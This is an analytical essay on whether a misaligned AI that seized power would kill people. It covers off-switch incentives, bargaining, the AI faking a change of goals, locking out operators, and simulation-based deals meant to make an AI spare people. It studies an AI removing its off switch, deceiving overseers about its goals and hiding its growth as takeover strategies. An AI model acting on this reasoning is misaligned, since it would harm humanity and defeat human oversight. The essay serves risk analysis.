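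The AI would also have its own reasons not to boil the oceans, because computers need cooling. But machines can work in places far too hot for people, so its own needs would not necessarily make it limit warming to 6°C or 12°C.

A better reason for hope is that the AGI might move its industry into space, where there is more sunlight and it could radiate waste heat without warming the Earth. Bostrom expected the cost of acquiring resources in space to fall sharply as technology improved. If the AGI moved all further growth off the planet after seven doublings of energy use, waste heat would warm the Earth by only about 1.5°C. But its industry on Earth would still use 128 times as much energy as people do now, and solar panels supplying that energy would cover about a quarter of the land.

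## People as a threat, and promises made to them

An AI that had moved its industry into space might want little from the Earth, but it could still have a reason to remove the people living there, who might switch it off, fight it or build a rival. Removing them would end these dangers, which adds to *g*, the AI's gain from removing people. But people who can hurt an AI can also do so while it is trying to kill them, which adds to *c*. So an AI doesn't always have more reason to attack people when they are more dangerous.

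### Building the next superintelligence

Soares argued in *But why would the AI kill us?* that people who had just built one superintelligence could build another. He thought people alone might stand no chance against the first, but a second could be a problem for it. The AI could try to make all its machines robust against any future rival, or watch everyone closely enough to stop them from building one. Soares thought killing people would probably be easier than either, especially since people would try to outwit the surveillance.

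The argument applies even to an AI that doesn't want people's land or energy, provided a rival could interfere with its plans. One commenter doubted that people would matter much as builders of rival AIs, because a superintelligence would be far better at making new AIs and so should worry more about whether its own successors would share its goals. Someone replied that it could have both problems. The commenter answered that people's next AI would matter only if the existing one soon stopped improving quickly, since otherwise the existing one would stay far ahead. This seems mostly right, although a less capable rival might still do serious damage.

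Paul Christiano thought the threat from people could matter a lot to a weak AI. It might threaten people to make them back down and then carry out its threats, or it might have no way to be sure it was safe except by killing them. For a very powerful AI, he called the threat from people "a rounding error". He estimated that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources on protection and face much less than a one-in-a-billion chance that people would seriously inconvenience it. He gave no calculation for these figures, but they could be wrong by a factor of a thousand without changing his conclusion.

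Christiano was more worried about AIs fighting one another. Soares replied that he expected a single AI to become dominant quickly, so such wars would be short. Even if several strong AIs kept each other in check, that might not protect people. Another commenter compared such AIs to the colonial powers, which constantly fought one another but still conquered other peoples.

### Killing, containing or ignoring people

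Soares compared killing people with guarding against them. An AI could also leave them alone and deal with a rival if one appeared.

| | What the AI needs | What failure could mean | Can it change course later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing people | Weapons that reach nearly everyone, and a way to manage without people | Open war with the survivors | Only if it can recreate people |
| Containing people | Control of chips and weapons, and constant surveillance | An uprising or a secret rival | Yes, it can still kill or release them |
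| Ignoring people | Nothing at first | A rival that it notices too late | Yes, until a rival is too strong to stop |

A commenter on Soares's post disputed his view that surveillance would be hard, arguing that several superintelligent "AI police" per person would take few resources compared with keeping that person alive. The guards would be copies of software and robots that the AIs already used everywhere else, and they could also serve as caretakers.

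Assigning four AI guards to each person is plausible for an advanced AI. A human brain uses about 20 watts. If AIs became as efficient as brains, four guards would need 80 watts, and guarding 8 billion people would take 640 gigawatts, or about 3% of the energy people use today. But a single data-centre processor can now draw 700 watts, so even one processor per person would take more than a quarter of today's energy use. An AI that had only just escaped human control could not power that many guards.

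An AGI might not need to kill people to stop them from building a rival. Another commenter thought an AI could easily seize people's advanced chips without killing anyone, and that very few AIs would kill people only to prevent a rival. People can't train a large model without thousands of processors, which only a few companies know how to make. Seizing the chips might not work forever, since the human brain supports general intelligence on 20 watts, and people might eventually learn to build a rival from much simpler hardware. A third commenter suggested destroying all human technology, but conceded that most people would then lose the supply chains that keep them alive. For this argument, that would also count as elimination.

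Soares's argument could hold even if guarding people took few resources, because containment might still fail. If there were a one-in-a-billion chance that people would escape and ruin the AI's plans, removing them would save the AI, on average, a billionth of everything it wanted, which could be worth more to it than the resources spent on guards. But the attempt to kill them would have to be even less risky than that. An AI with that much control over people could probably kill them safely too, so its choice would depend on differences almost too small to estimate. Even a small value placed on people could then decide the outcome.

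### What an off switch costs the AI

Soares's argument is about what people might build, but a more general version is about their existing power to switch an AI off or change its goal. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) treats this power as a source of expected loss for an AI with almost any goal. Suppose an AI would achieve 100 if nobody interfered, but there is a 10% chance that people will intervene, which would reduce that by 80 on average. The AI's expected loss is 8, so it expects to achieve 92. This is true whether its goal is to make paperclips or find prime numbers, as long as it has to keep running to do so.

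There are two important exceptions. An AI whose goal requires people to exist and do well would fail at that goal if it eliminated them, though it might still take away their control. An AI might also think that people would catch its mistakes or correct its goal, so their power to intervene could be more useful to it than harmful. An AI that agreed with Musk's suggestion that people are civilisation's safety net would have a reason of this kind.

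Clark compares four ways in which an AI could respond:

- comply and accept the risk
- make itself indispensable, so that people are reluctant to intervene
- influence people, so that they are less likely to want to
- remove them.

Eliminating people ends the risk they pose, but the AI also loses the electricity, hardware and repairs they supply. If these are worth 30 to the AI in the example, it achieves only 70 after a successful attack, compared with 92 if it complies. If it is nearly self-sufficient and would lose only 1, a successful attack gives it 99. A failed attack is likely to provoke the intervention the AI feared. If failure would leave it with nothing, attacking is better than complying only when the chance of failure is below 1 − 92/99, or about 7%, and that ignores whatever the attack itself would use up.

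The AI might do better by influencing people. If it brought the chance of intervention down from 10% to 1%, it would expect to achieve 99.2 without attacking anyone. Even an attack that was sure to succeed would then make it slightly worse off. Clark points out that, in general, the less likely people are to intervene, the less an AI can gain by reducing that chance further. People could be disempowered without being eliminated, left alive and well but unable to stop the AI.

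The people who can switch an AI off are also a small group, mostly its operators, developers and regulators. Clark points out that an AI could lock them out and lose very little of what humanity supplies. An off switch therefore gives the AI a reason to act against a few thousand people at most. For the off switch to be a reason to kill everyone, the AI would also have to expect the rest of humanity to fight back or build a rival.

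All the numbers in this example are invented, and different ones would reverse the result. Clark concedes that "direction without magnitude yields an incentive, not a prediction". We can know that an AI has some reason to get rid of its off switch without knowing whether that reason outweighs anything else.

### The timing problem

People are most dangerous to an AI while it is weak, because they can still find its computers and turn them off. But that is also when it depends most on their labor. Once it can run everything itself, it is probably much harder to hurt. Its reasons to fear people and to keep them are therefore strongest at about the same time, and both weaken as it grows stronger.

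The danger depends on whether the AI stops needing people before or after they stop being a threat to it. If it is safe from people while it still needs them, it never has a good reason to kill them in self-defence, because they would no longer be much of a threat by the time it could manage without them. But if it can manage without people while they can still destroy it, there is a dangerous period until they no longer can. The AI in the last example was in such a period when it gained only 1 from people's supplies and lost 8 to their interference.

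There is some reason to expect the AI to be safe from people by the time it could survive without them. To survive without people, it would need its own chip factories, power stations and robots. If it got them by taking over the existing ones, people would lose most of what they needed to fight it or build a rival. But if it secretly built a separate economy somewhere isolated, as Hobson imagined, people would keep theirs, along with their nuclear weapons. An AI with a small, vulnerable economy of its own might have more reason to attack than a weaker or stronger AI.

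### When cooperation is better than attack

A weak AI can also find itself in such a bad position that it has little to lose. Shulman argued that what matters is how much an AI expects to get from cooperating, compared with what it would get if an attack succeeded or failed. Let these be worth *C*, *A* and *F* to the AI. It does better by attacking if its chance of success is greater than

(*C* − *F*) / (*A* − *F*)

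Suppose victory is worth 100 to an AI and defeat is worth 0. If it gets 92 by cooperating, it should attack only if its chance of winning is above 92%. An AI that expects people to replace it next week might get only 5 by cooperating, so a 6% chance of winning is enough. Frightened people who are quick to shut AIs down could therefore make an attack more likely, although they would also catch some AIs before they became dangerous.

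Shulman suggested two ways to make cooperation more attractive. Developers could build AIs whose wants take few resources to satisfy, and people could commit to treating cooperative AIs well. If an AI could get 99.9% of what it wanted by cooperating, it would need to be more than 99.9% sure of victory before it attacked. This is a strong protection against an AI that might lose, but no protection against one that is certain to win without losing anything, because it would still have reason to attack for the last 0.1%.

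People would also have to convince the AI that they would keep their promises. An AI that accepted an off switch in return for good treatment would have no way to enforce the agreement afterwards. Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that such bargains are unusually hard to strike because they change the balance of power between the two sides. The same problem arises if people let an AI improve itself, except that the AI then gains the power.

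### Why a growing AI can't easily promise peace

Goldstein uses a model from the study of war in which two sides can either fight over something or divide it. Fighting destroys part of it, so there should always be some division that both prefer. Suppose an AI has a 30% chance of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of everything. War is worth 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of the total to people and 0.3 × 0.8 = 24% to the AI. Any agreement that gives the AI between 24% and 44% is better for both than war.

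The AI and people might still fight if they disagreed about who would win. If the AI thought it had a 70% chance and people thought they had a 60% chance, the AI would demand at least 56% and people at least 48%, which add up to more than 100%. They would likely disagree, because nobody has fought such a war and AI is hard to measure. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) observe in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that governments can't count AI as they count planes or missiles.

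Even if both sides agree about the odds, the AI's growing strength can lead to war. Suppose they expect to divide the same amount twice, now and later, and that a war now would settle both divisions but leave only 80% of each amount. The AI's chance of winning is 30% now but will be 90% later. If people fight now, they can expect 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% each time, or 1.12 in total. If they wait, a later war would be worth only 0.1 × 0.8 = 8% to them, so the AI will need to offer them only 8% to avoid one. Even if it gives them everything today, they will get only 1.08 in total, so they do better by attacking now.

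A promise could prevent this war if people could trust it. Suppose the AI promised people everything now and 30% later. They would get 1.3 and the AI would get 0.7, compared with the 1.12 and 0.48 they could expect from fighting. But people can foresee that when the time came, the AI could keep 92% instead of 70% and they could no longer stop it, so they have no reason to trust the promise. An AI that expects them to attack for this reason might attack first, or hide how quickly it is growing.

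Goldstein's analysis covers AIs that are about as powerful as people. He accepts that it doesn't apply to much stronger ones, because they would lose almost nothing by going to war, much as a person loses almost nothing by stepping on an anthill. The analysis therefore applies only while people still have something to bargain with.

### Could an AI change its goals to keep a promise?

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, consider a more radical solution. In their story, an AGI wants only paperclips, and its programmers are thinking of turning it off. It considers promising to look after them, but it would break this promise as soon as it no longer feared them, and they would probably realise that. So it changes its own goal to give equal weight to paperclips and the programmers' wishes. It later realises that everyone else has reason to fear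 it too, and gives a third of the weight to humanity's flourishing. By the time it is powerful enough to turn everyone into paperclips, it no longer wants to.

If this is realistic, an AI that began by placing no intrinsic value on people might come to value them because it found the change useful, which would make Premise 1 false. This is surprising because an AI that wants paperclips should normally want to keep wanting them, since it will make fewer if it stops. Miller and colleagues reply that the AI might make more paperclips if the change persuades people not to turn it off. Pretending to care would not have the same effect if people could see its real goal.

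They give three conditions that would probably have to hold:

- The AI expects the change to be an improvement by the standards of its old goal.
- It needs other agents to treat it well.
- They can at least partly observe what its goal is.

The argument has a serious limitation, which is that it applies only if the AGI needs others to treat it well. Miller and colleagues say that an AI that rapidly became the most powerful agent around would probably not change its goal. Even a weaker AI would need to care only about those who could stop it. In the story, the AGI extends its concern to all of humanity because outsiders might turn it off. If only a few hundred people could do that, the same reasoning would not protect anyone else.

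The AI would also do better if it could fake the change. Suppose a real change would give it an 80% chance of being allowed to run, and keeping its promise would then take half its resources. It could expect to get 40% of what it would have with complete freedom, so faking is better if the chance of fooling people is above 40%. If looking after people took only 1% of its resources, that threshold would rise to 79%. A real change is therefore much more plausible if people ask for little.

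An AI's change of goal can be real but temporary. Miller and colleagues suggest that an AI might first hide a virus that later restores its old goal. After the change, the AI would no longer want its old goal back and might search for the virus, but people could never be sure it had found everything. They would therefore find the change less convincing, which makes it less useful to the AI.

Other agents could also persuade the AI to give up its new goal. In another of the paper's examples, an AI that wants paperclips and an AI that wants thumbtacks form an alliance, and each adopts a goal that values paperclips and thumbtacks equally. A stronger AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens war unless they adopt its goal. Under their shared goal, the extra thumbtacks are worth more than the lost paperclips, so they agree, and the AI that once wanted only paperclips now wants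 to get rid of them.

People could lose out in the same way to an AI that valued both them and paperclips. Miller and colleagues think the paperclip maximiser could have protected itself by refusing any later change that was bad for paperclips. To be safe, people would have to insist on a similar rule against changes that are bad for them.

An AI might be able to make its promise credible without valuing people at all, by giving itself a strong aversion to breaking its word. It would then satisfy premise 1 but not premise 5, because it would refuse to kill people even when their deaths would otherwise benefit it. How well this protected people would depend on exactly what it had promised. The ability to change its own motives could also make its threats credible. Omohundro suggested that an AI might give itself a desire for revenge to deter attacks. Such an AI might make people suffer for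 a failed attempt to switch it off.

The biggest practical difficulty is that an AI would have to edit its own goals precisely, and people would have to be able to check the result. According to a reply under *But why would the AI kill us?*, nobody knows how to specify a language model's preferences or has an easy way to write the right ones into it. Goldstein also notes that AI systems are notoriously hard to interpret. People would have to learn to interpret them while they were still strong enough for the AI to need their trust. If people could read an AI's goals that well, they could also find out during its development whether it cared about them, and they would need its promises much less.

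## What it would cost to spare people

Threats and promises protect people only as long as people can hurt the AI. After that, their survival depends on how much the AI would lose by sparing them and whether it has any motive to accept that loss.

In his reply to Soares, Paul Christiano guessed that killing people would get an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources than it would otherwise have. He pointed out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year for the whole species, which makes a billionth about $100,000 a year. He thought most societies would pay much more than $100 for many things that matter little to them, such as helping aliens or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

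### The price of a short delay

Ryan Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives a fuller analysis, though he warned that these were "pretty low-effort notes" on a very speculative topic. Like Christiano, he thought the main drawback of sparing people would be delay. If an AI's industry grew as fast as possible, it would make the Earth uninhabitable, so the AI would have to slow down while it moved people into shelters. Greenblatt thought this would probably take less than a month and very likely less than a year. Christiano also guessed closer to a month, and added that anyone who expects AI to improve extremely fast should expect a delay of only hours or days.

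A delay matters even to a very patient AI because the universe is expanding, which carries distant galaxies out of reach. According to Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, the region we could ever affect is now a sphere with a radius of 16.5 billion light years. Measured against the galaxies in it, this radius shrinks by about one light year every year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the share of the region lost each year is about

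3 × 1 / 16.5 billion ≈ 1 / 5.5 billion

Ord rounds this to one part in 5 billion, or about three of the 20 billion galaxies within reach. The proportion is much the same for spacecraft travelling at anything from 2% to 100% of the speed of light. The estimate assumes that the expansion of the universe will keep accelerating, as the standard model of cosmology predicts. Pablo and Leo's *Astronomical waste* summarises a rougher estimate, made by Christiano in 2013, that each year of delay loses no more than about one part in 10 billion of what is achievable.

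We can use Ord's figure to check Greenblatt's guesses, some of which come from his replies to comments on the notes.

| What the AI preserves | Length of delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|---|
| People and a livable Earth | 1 year | 1 in 5 billion |
| People in shelters | 1 month | 1 in 60 billion |
| Brain scans only | 2 days | about 1 in a trillion |

Greenblatt thought the first two delays would probably be shorter than this. For brain scans, he directly guessed a loss of a trillionth of the AI's resources, which corresponds to a two-day delay. He was almost sure that leaving the Earth livable would delay the AI by less than three years, and a full three years would lose it one galaxy in 1.7 billion. His claim that the AI would lose less than a billionth of its long-run resources by letting people survive is therefore correct if his guesses about the delays are right.

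In the comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt pointed out that scanning people could delay the AI about as long as sheltering them, since it would have to round them up either way. Once people were safe, looking after them would take almost none of the AI's resources. If each galaxy contains 100 billion stars, giving humanity one star would use up one in 2 billion trillion.

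### Impatient AIs

These figures are for an AI that values a galaxy equally whether it gets it now or in a billion years. If an AI discounts the future, a delay makes everything it achieves worth less. At a yearly discount rate of 5%, postponing everything by a month loses

1 − 1.05^(−1/12) ≈ 0.4%

of its value. That is about 240 million times the share of galaxies that a patient AI would lose. Much lower discount rates also make a big difference:

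| Yearly discount rate | Share of value lost in a month's delay |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 60 billion |
| 0.001% | 1 in 1.2 million |
| 0.1% | 1 in 12,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 1,200 |
| 5% | 1 in 250 |

Redwood Research's notes count an AI as impatient if a month's delay would lose it much more than a millionth of what it values. By that standard, an AI with a discount rate of even 0.1% is very impatient, though that rate would be remarkably low for a person.

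Impatience also changes which resources the AI cares about. If it discounts the future at 5% a year, anything it gets in a thousand years is worth almost nothing to it now, so it has little use for other galaxies. The land and energy on Earth would be a much larger share of everything it wanted. But Greenblatt argues that an impatient AI is less likely to take over. Winning might take so long that the prize would lose much of its value to the AI, and the AI would have more reason to accept a deal that benefited it immediately.

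A more patient AI therefore has more reason to invest in machines that replace human workers, but it would give up much less by sparing the people those machines replace.

### Races between AIs

Even a patient AI might be unable to risk a delay if it had rivals. Christiano thought this was the most likely reason for people to die after a takeover.

Suppose two AIs of equal size each double their industry every year and eventually divide the reachable universe in proportion to their size. If one stops for a month to shelter people, the other ends up 2^(1/12), or about 1.06, times as large, so the one that stopped gets 48.6% of the universe instead of 50%. If their industry doubles every month instead, the one that stopped gets only a third. And if the larger AI can destroy the smaller one, the one that stopped could lose everything.

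The AIs could avoid this by agreeing to wait together, since each would then keep its half. Greenblatt therefore considers a race dangerous only if the AIs can't coordinate and any one of them would lose a substantial share by sparing people. One AI could also build the shelters while the rest compensated it for the lost time. But they would have to trust one another to keep the agreement, and at least one of them would have to want people to live.

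### A tiny cost is still a cost

None of these estimates is zero. So if an AI is strictly indifferent to people and nobody else gives it a reason to keep them alive, it has some reason to let them die, even if saving them would mean losing only one galaxy in 60 billion. Greenblatt accepts this, and expects that if AIs had effectively all power and no motive to keep people alive, everyone would die, probably as a by-product of industrial growth.

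In *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI would have to care about people at least a little to preserve them, even if the cost were tiny. Keeping a pile of forty-one stones in your house would cost you almost nothing, but you almost certainly don't do it. They think an AI probably won't care about people even a little.

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little*, an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky also compared the AI to a billionaire. Leaving a gap in a Dyson sphere so that sunlight could reach the Earth would reduce the energy the AI collects by about one part in 2.2 billion. He calculated that this is like asking Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion, and he doubted that Arnault would agree.

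The comparison shows that being rich isn't a reason to give money to any particular person. But rich people do give far more than $77 to causes they care about. Christiano's $100 and Yudkowsky's $77 are both tiny sums, and the two men disagree only about whether humanity would be a cause the AI cares about.

How strong a motive an AI needs to spare people depends on how much it would lose by sparing them. If sparing them means a month's delay, then *g*, the gain from not sparing them, is about a sixty-billionth of everything a patient AI could have. The AI would then spare people if it valued their survival for its own sake at even a fifty-billionth of that total.

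A slight chance that people would prove useful could also be enough reason to spare them. A one-in-a-billion chance that living people would later improve the AI's results by 2% would also be worth, on average, a fifty-billionth of those results. But it would not protect everyone, since a few thousand people in a shelter might be just as useful.

A very small motive to spare people also would not protect them during a takeover. If killing them raised an AI's chance of winning by one percentage point, its expected gain would be 1% of everything it would have if it won. An AI willing to give up only a thousandth of its resources to spare people would still kill them for that gain.

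### Would an AI care slightly?

Christiano thinks it quite likely that an AI would be slightly kind to weaker creatures, because people are. He estimates that humanity would collectively devote much more than a millionth of its resources to helping weaker creatures get what they want. People still kill cows, because it gets them something they want much more. Kindness this weak protects a creature only when killing it brings almost no benefit, and by Christiano's figures, an AI would gain almost nothing by killing people.

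He took Soares and Yudkowsky to be about 90% sure that an AI would use less than a trillionth of its resources this way, a share a million times smaller than the one people use. He thought this was far too confident, because humanity is the only intelligent species anyone has observed.

Yudkowsky attributes human kindness to accidents in human evolution, such as our ancestors' need to trade favours and their habit of living among relatives. He thinks an AI is very unlikely to repeat them. Christiano replied that if about ten separate accidents each made people kinder, kindness can't be so hard to produce. An AI's development would include its own accidents, some of which might also make it kinder. Developers train AIs to imitate people, who are often kind, and reward the AIs for at least seeming kind.

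He found one opposing argument more convincing. Evolution made people kind before they were clever enough to work out when kindness didn't benefit them, whereas developers keep training an AI as it gets smarter. But he thought continued training would remove an AI's kindness only if being kind made it do worse in that training.

Soares's main objection was that an AI could care about people's preferences in a huge number of ways, most of which would not give them a good future. It might grant their wishes and let them ruin themselves. It is hard to say what satisfying a baby's preferences would mean, or whether the baby should be allowed to grow up. Soares also doubted that people are kind in the way Christiano described. If he could satisfy every fish's preferences for $5, he would rather spend the money helping the fish develop until they could understand friendship.

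Christiano answered that most people who tried to help a creature would stop if it strongly objected. They wouldn't need a perfect theory of its interests to realise that it didn't want to die. By the end of the exchange, Soares had moved somewhat towards thinking that an AI might keep people alive and "warp them in some direction it prefers". He thought the chance of this might be at least 1 in 1,000.

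In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares consider an AI that picks up millions or billions of preferences from its training data, including one for "free people getting what they want". The AI devotes a millionth or a billionth of the universe to that preference. They mostly doubt that AIs would absorb preferences as people do, which they suspect is a result of peer pressure and tribal ancestry.

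### A share of everything, or a fixed amount?

An AI that cares about people might still not spare them, even if doing so would take only a small share of its resources. One commenter on Greenblatt's notes gave the example of someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at $0.05. That person would spend their whole fruit budget on peaches rather than set aside 1% for apples. Similarly, an AI might prefer a universe with people to an otherwise identical one without them, but always choose another galaxy over people.

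Numbers made up by another of Redwood Research's readers show the difference. Suppose an AI counts each human death as a loss of 1 and each star it can use as a gain of 1,000. Killing 8 billion people would then be as bad for it as losing 8 million stars. If it expanded by three galaxies a year, with 100 billion stars in each, it would lose about 9,500 stars for every second of delay. Saving everyone would therefore justify a delay of only about 14 minutes, although the reader thought this AI would slow its growth to save people.

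A month's delay loses about a quarter of a galaxy, or 25 billion stars. This AI would accept that delay only if it valued each person at more than three stars.

Greenblatt replied that he was predicting a different kind of motive, which would lead an AI to spend perhaps a billionth of its resources on people however much it had. He thinks people often have motives like this, and that even fairly strict utilitarians, who judge actions by the total good they produce, probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. He concedes that an AI that cared only about the final arrangement of matter would have no such motive.

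Critics in the discussion of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* gave several reasons to doubt that a superintelligence would be like people in this respect. One thought that ignoring the size of the stakes was a human weakness, and that an AI with the same weakness would be much less capable. Another pointed out that an AI might care slightly about a vast number of things, so people would have to compete with all of them. A third thought it might satisfy its interest in people with a substitute that takes fewer resources, as a plush toy can satisfy someone who would like a pet. An AI that cared as much about whales and chimpanzees as about people would also have to preserve whole ecosystems, which would take longer than building shelters.

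The first objection seems too strong, because an AI can pursue most of its goals very efficiently and still refuse to do certain things, however much it would gain. But the objections show that an AI won't necessarily spare people just because doing so takes a tiny share of its resources. If it weighs people against stars one by one, a sixty-billionth of the universe is an enormous amount to give up.

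Greenblatt also accepts that an AI might care enough and still fail to act. Companies and governments are bad at pursuing minor goals unrelated to their main work, and an AI might likewise never get round to saving people.

### How many people would die?

Greenblatt used these considerations to estimate the effects of a takeover by misaligned AIs. He expected about half of the people alive today to die and put the chance of human extinction within 300 years at 25%. His figures for each cause follow.

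| Cause | Chance of extinction | Average share of people killed |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth | 15% | about 30% |
| Violence during the takeover | 5% | 25% |
| An active wish to kill or drastically alter people | 4% | at most about 8% |

The figures for takeover violence assume that industrial growth has not caused extinction. For the last cause, Greenblatt gave only an 8% chance of many deaths, so the average share of people killed should be at most about 8%.

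He began with industrial growth. He thought there was an 85% chance that the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and a 15% chance that such a motive would not be enough, because of impatience, races or simple neglect. The motive therefore exists and is enough in

0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 72%

of takeovers. In the other 28%, industrial growth would kill a large share of people. Greenblatt reduced this to about 25% because some AIs might not want to grow quickly.

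The rest of the arithmetic roughly works. If the three causes are independent, the chance that people avoid extinction is 0.85 × 0.95 × 0.96, or about 78%, which leaves a 22% chance of extinction. Greenblatt rounds this up to 25%. In the remaining 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die, which adds 26 percentage points and brings the expected share of people who die to 51%. His figures for deaths short of extinction also combine to about 35%.

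Greenblatt's estimate of a 15% chance of extinction from industrial growth looks slightly low. He allows a 15% chance that the AIs have no motive to keep people alive, and he expects everyone to die in that case. That alone accounts for the full 15%, leaving almost no room for cases in which the AIs have a motive but it isn't enough.

Greenblatt's estimate for takeover violence is mostly a judgement about tactics. He gave moderate weight to the fact that human coups usually kill a small share of a country's people. A commenter objected that coup leaders want living people to rule over, whereas an AI might not. Another worried that an AI might start a nuclear war to weaken humanity, though Greenblatt guessed this would kill less than a quarter of people.

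Greenblatt later became less optimistic, raising his estimate of the chance that industrial growth would kill most people to about 35%. He also estimated only about a 35% chance that AIs would intrinsically care enough about people to spend a ten-billionth of their resources on them, although he said roughly 50% in another comment. A ten-billionth is enough for a delay of about six months. Much of his remaining optimism depends on the possibility that aliens or other outsiders would compensate the AI for keeping people alive.

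If we leave out such payments and keep Greenblatt's 15% chance that a motive falls short, a 35% chance of intrinsic concern protects people from industrial growth in only about 30% of takeovers. His overall estimate of 50% deaths is therefore much too low for an AI that fits premise 1 and gets nothing from outsiders, a case in which he himself expects everyone to die.

Yudkowsky and Soares think most misaligned AIs would be close to that case. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they write that it is "overwhelmingly more likely that AI kills everyone". They don't claim to be certain, and they compare the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison, even though a doctor might conceivably save him.

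Another critic, writing in 2026, expected about 89% of people to die in a takeover. He thought an AI was likely to kill either very few people or nearly everyone. He argued that people who saw that the oceans were about to boil would fight back, so the AI would first have to disarm or exterminate them. Once armies, hospitals and power grids had failed, little would keep the survivors alive. He compared this to fatal plane crashes, about half of which kill everyone on board.

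The point about fighting back is a good reason to doubt that an AI would kill billions by accident and then leave the rest alone. The comparison with plane crashes is weaker, because people are spread across a planet and don't all hit the ground together as passengers do. Wars and plagues have often killed a large minority of a population.

The 89% also depends heavily on what counts as a takeover. The critic gave a 29% chance that superintelligence would kill everyone or leave only a tiny captive population, an 8% chance that it would kill between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it would kill fewer than 1%. We get his result if we count only the first two groups as takeovers and assume that half of people die in the second:

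(29 + 8 × 0.5) / (29 + 8) ≈ 89%

This leaves out takeovers in which hardly anyone dies, the outcome that Christiano and Greenblatt think a slight motive to spare people could produce. If such takeovers made up 10 of the 63 percentage points, the expected share of deaths would fall to about 70%.

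## Rewards and penalties from simulators, aliens and other AIs

Greenblatt thinks outsiders might reward an AI for keeping people alive. If they did, premise 2 would be false even if the AI had nothing left to learn about people. The reward might not have to be large, because a patient AI that waits a month to shelter people loses only about one part in 60 billion of what it could have.

### Is this a test?

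An AI that has just taken over can't rule out that it is in a simulation, run by someone who is watching how it treats people. In 2007, Rolf Nelson suggested using this doubt to protect humanity. As Turchin describes it, Nelson promised that if people built a friendly superintelligence, it would simulate the rogue AIs they might have built instead and switch off any that destroyed their simulated humanity. A real rogue AI might then spare people in case it was one of the simulated AIs.

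Turchin posted the first version of his own message in November 2017, addressed to a "young" AI, one that has started to improve itself but is not yet superintelligent. He suggested that simulations might contain other simulations, so an AI that broke out of one could never be sure it had reached the real world. A reader of the first version objected that an AI would discount the arguments of someone so eager to survive. Turchin replied that this eagerness makes some offers more credible, since a person who offers ten paperclips for his life has a strong motive to hand them over. The reader answered that such a person could also be lying.

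The 2023 open letter to a future superintelligence made a similar promise, and David Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024) turned the idea into a detailed offer. If people succeed in building a superintelligence that shares their values and go on to settle much of the universe, Matolcsi wants some of them to simulate societies that are about to lose control of an AI. An AI that takes over one of these societies passes the test if it does three things:

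- It stops anyone from building another dangerous AI but otherwise leaves people unharmed.
- It changes its own code so that it will let people live freely on Earth for at least a billion years.
- It makes this change before it becomes clever enough to find out whether it is in a simulation.

The simulators then reveal themselves and give the AI 10 real planets. An AI that fails gets, at best, a server to run on. The third condition matters most in the real world, because by the time an AI that followed the rules realised that nobody was testing it, it would already have made itself unable to harm people.

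Let *p* be the AI's estimate of the chance that it is in such a test, *R* the reward for passing, and *k* what it gives up by sparing people if its world is real. Sparing them is better if

*pR* > (1 − *p*)*k*

When *p* is small, this is almost the same as *pR* > *k*. If sparing people means giving up one planet and the reward is 10 planets, *p* has to be above 1/11, or about 9%.

Ten planets would not nearly make up for a month's delay, which loses about 25 billion stars. Matolcsi recognises this problem and proposes giving an AI significantly more than it expects to lose. He thinks enough people care about their families' survival to raise a fraction of one part in ten million of humanity's future resources. If an AI expected a full ten-millionth of a universe as large as its own, it should accept a month's delay as long as *p* was above about 1 in 6,000.

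*alignment by default the simulation hypothesis* compares the chance that an AI is being tested in a simulation with Yudkowsky's estimate that leaving Earth its sunlight would take 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the AI's income. It suggests that an AI would surely think a test more likely than that. But this is the right threshold only if the simulators' reward would equal the AI's whole income. If the reward were a ten-millionth of that income, the chance of a test would have to be about 0.45%.

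### Reasons to doubt the reward

Soares saw no particular reason to expect simulators to reward an AI for being nice to people, and they could just as well reward it for pursuing its own goals ruthlessly. If *p*′ is the chance of a test that gives the same reward for killing people, the AI should replace *p* in the calculation with *p* − *p*′, which could be zero or negative. Matolcsi answers that humanity's descendants have an obvious reason to simulate this moment in history, and that he published his offer partly so that AIs would find it. I think this makes *p* larger than *p*′, but it doesn't establish how large either of them is.

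The people who are supposed to provide the reward might also change their minds. One commenter argued that nothing anyone does now can bind humanity after it has won, and compared Matolcsi's promise to a child's vow to spend all his money on comic books when he grows up. Matolcsi replied that an adult probably would keep a solemn childhood promise to spend a hundred-millionth of his wealth on action figures. Another commenter thought an AI would still accept the deal if it saw only an even chance of the promise being kept. That seems right if the reward is much more than twice what the AI needs.

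In *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, Yudkowsky and Soares criticise a more modest plan, in which developers release an AI from one simulation into a larger one several times, so that once it is in the real world it still can't be sure that it has left the last simulation. They argue that an AI has many ways to tell, and that today's AIs can often tell when someone is testing them. Matolcsi agrees that people can't build a convincing enough simulation with current technology, but the simulators he imagines would have the resources of many galaxies and could tamper with the AI's senses and even its thinking.

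Penalties are probably less effective than rewards. Soares argues that a sensible AI would ignore threats, because giving in encourages others to make more. Nelson's promise to switch off disobedient copies looks like such a threat. Matolcsi tries to avoid the problem by ensuring that even an AI that fails is better off than if nobody had created it.

### Aliens who might buy survivors

An AI that spreads through space might meet aliens who would pay for people. In the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares accepted that an AI might plausibly save people's brain states and sell them to alien trading partners. He did not find this very comforting, because some buyers might be kind but others might alter people to suit their own tastes.

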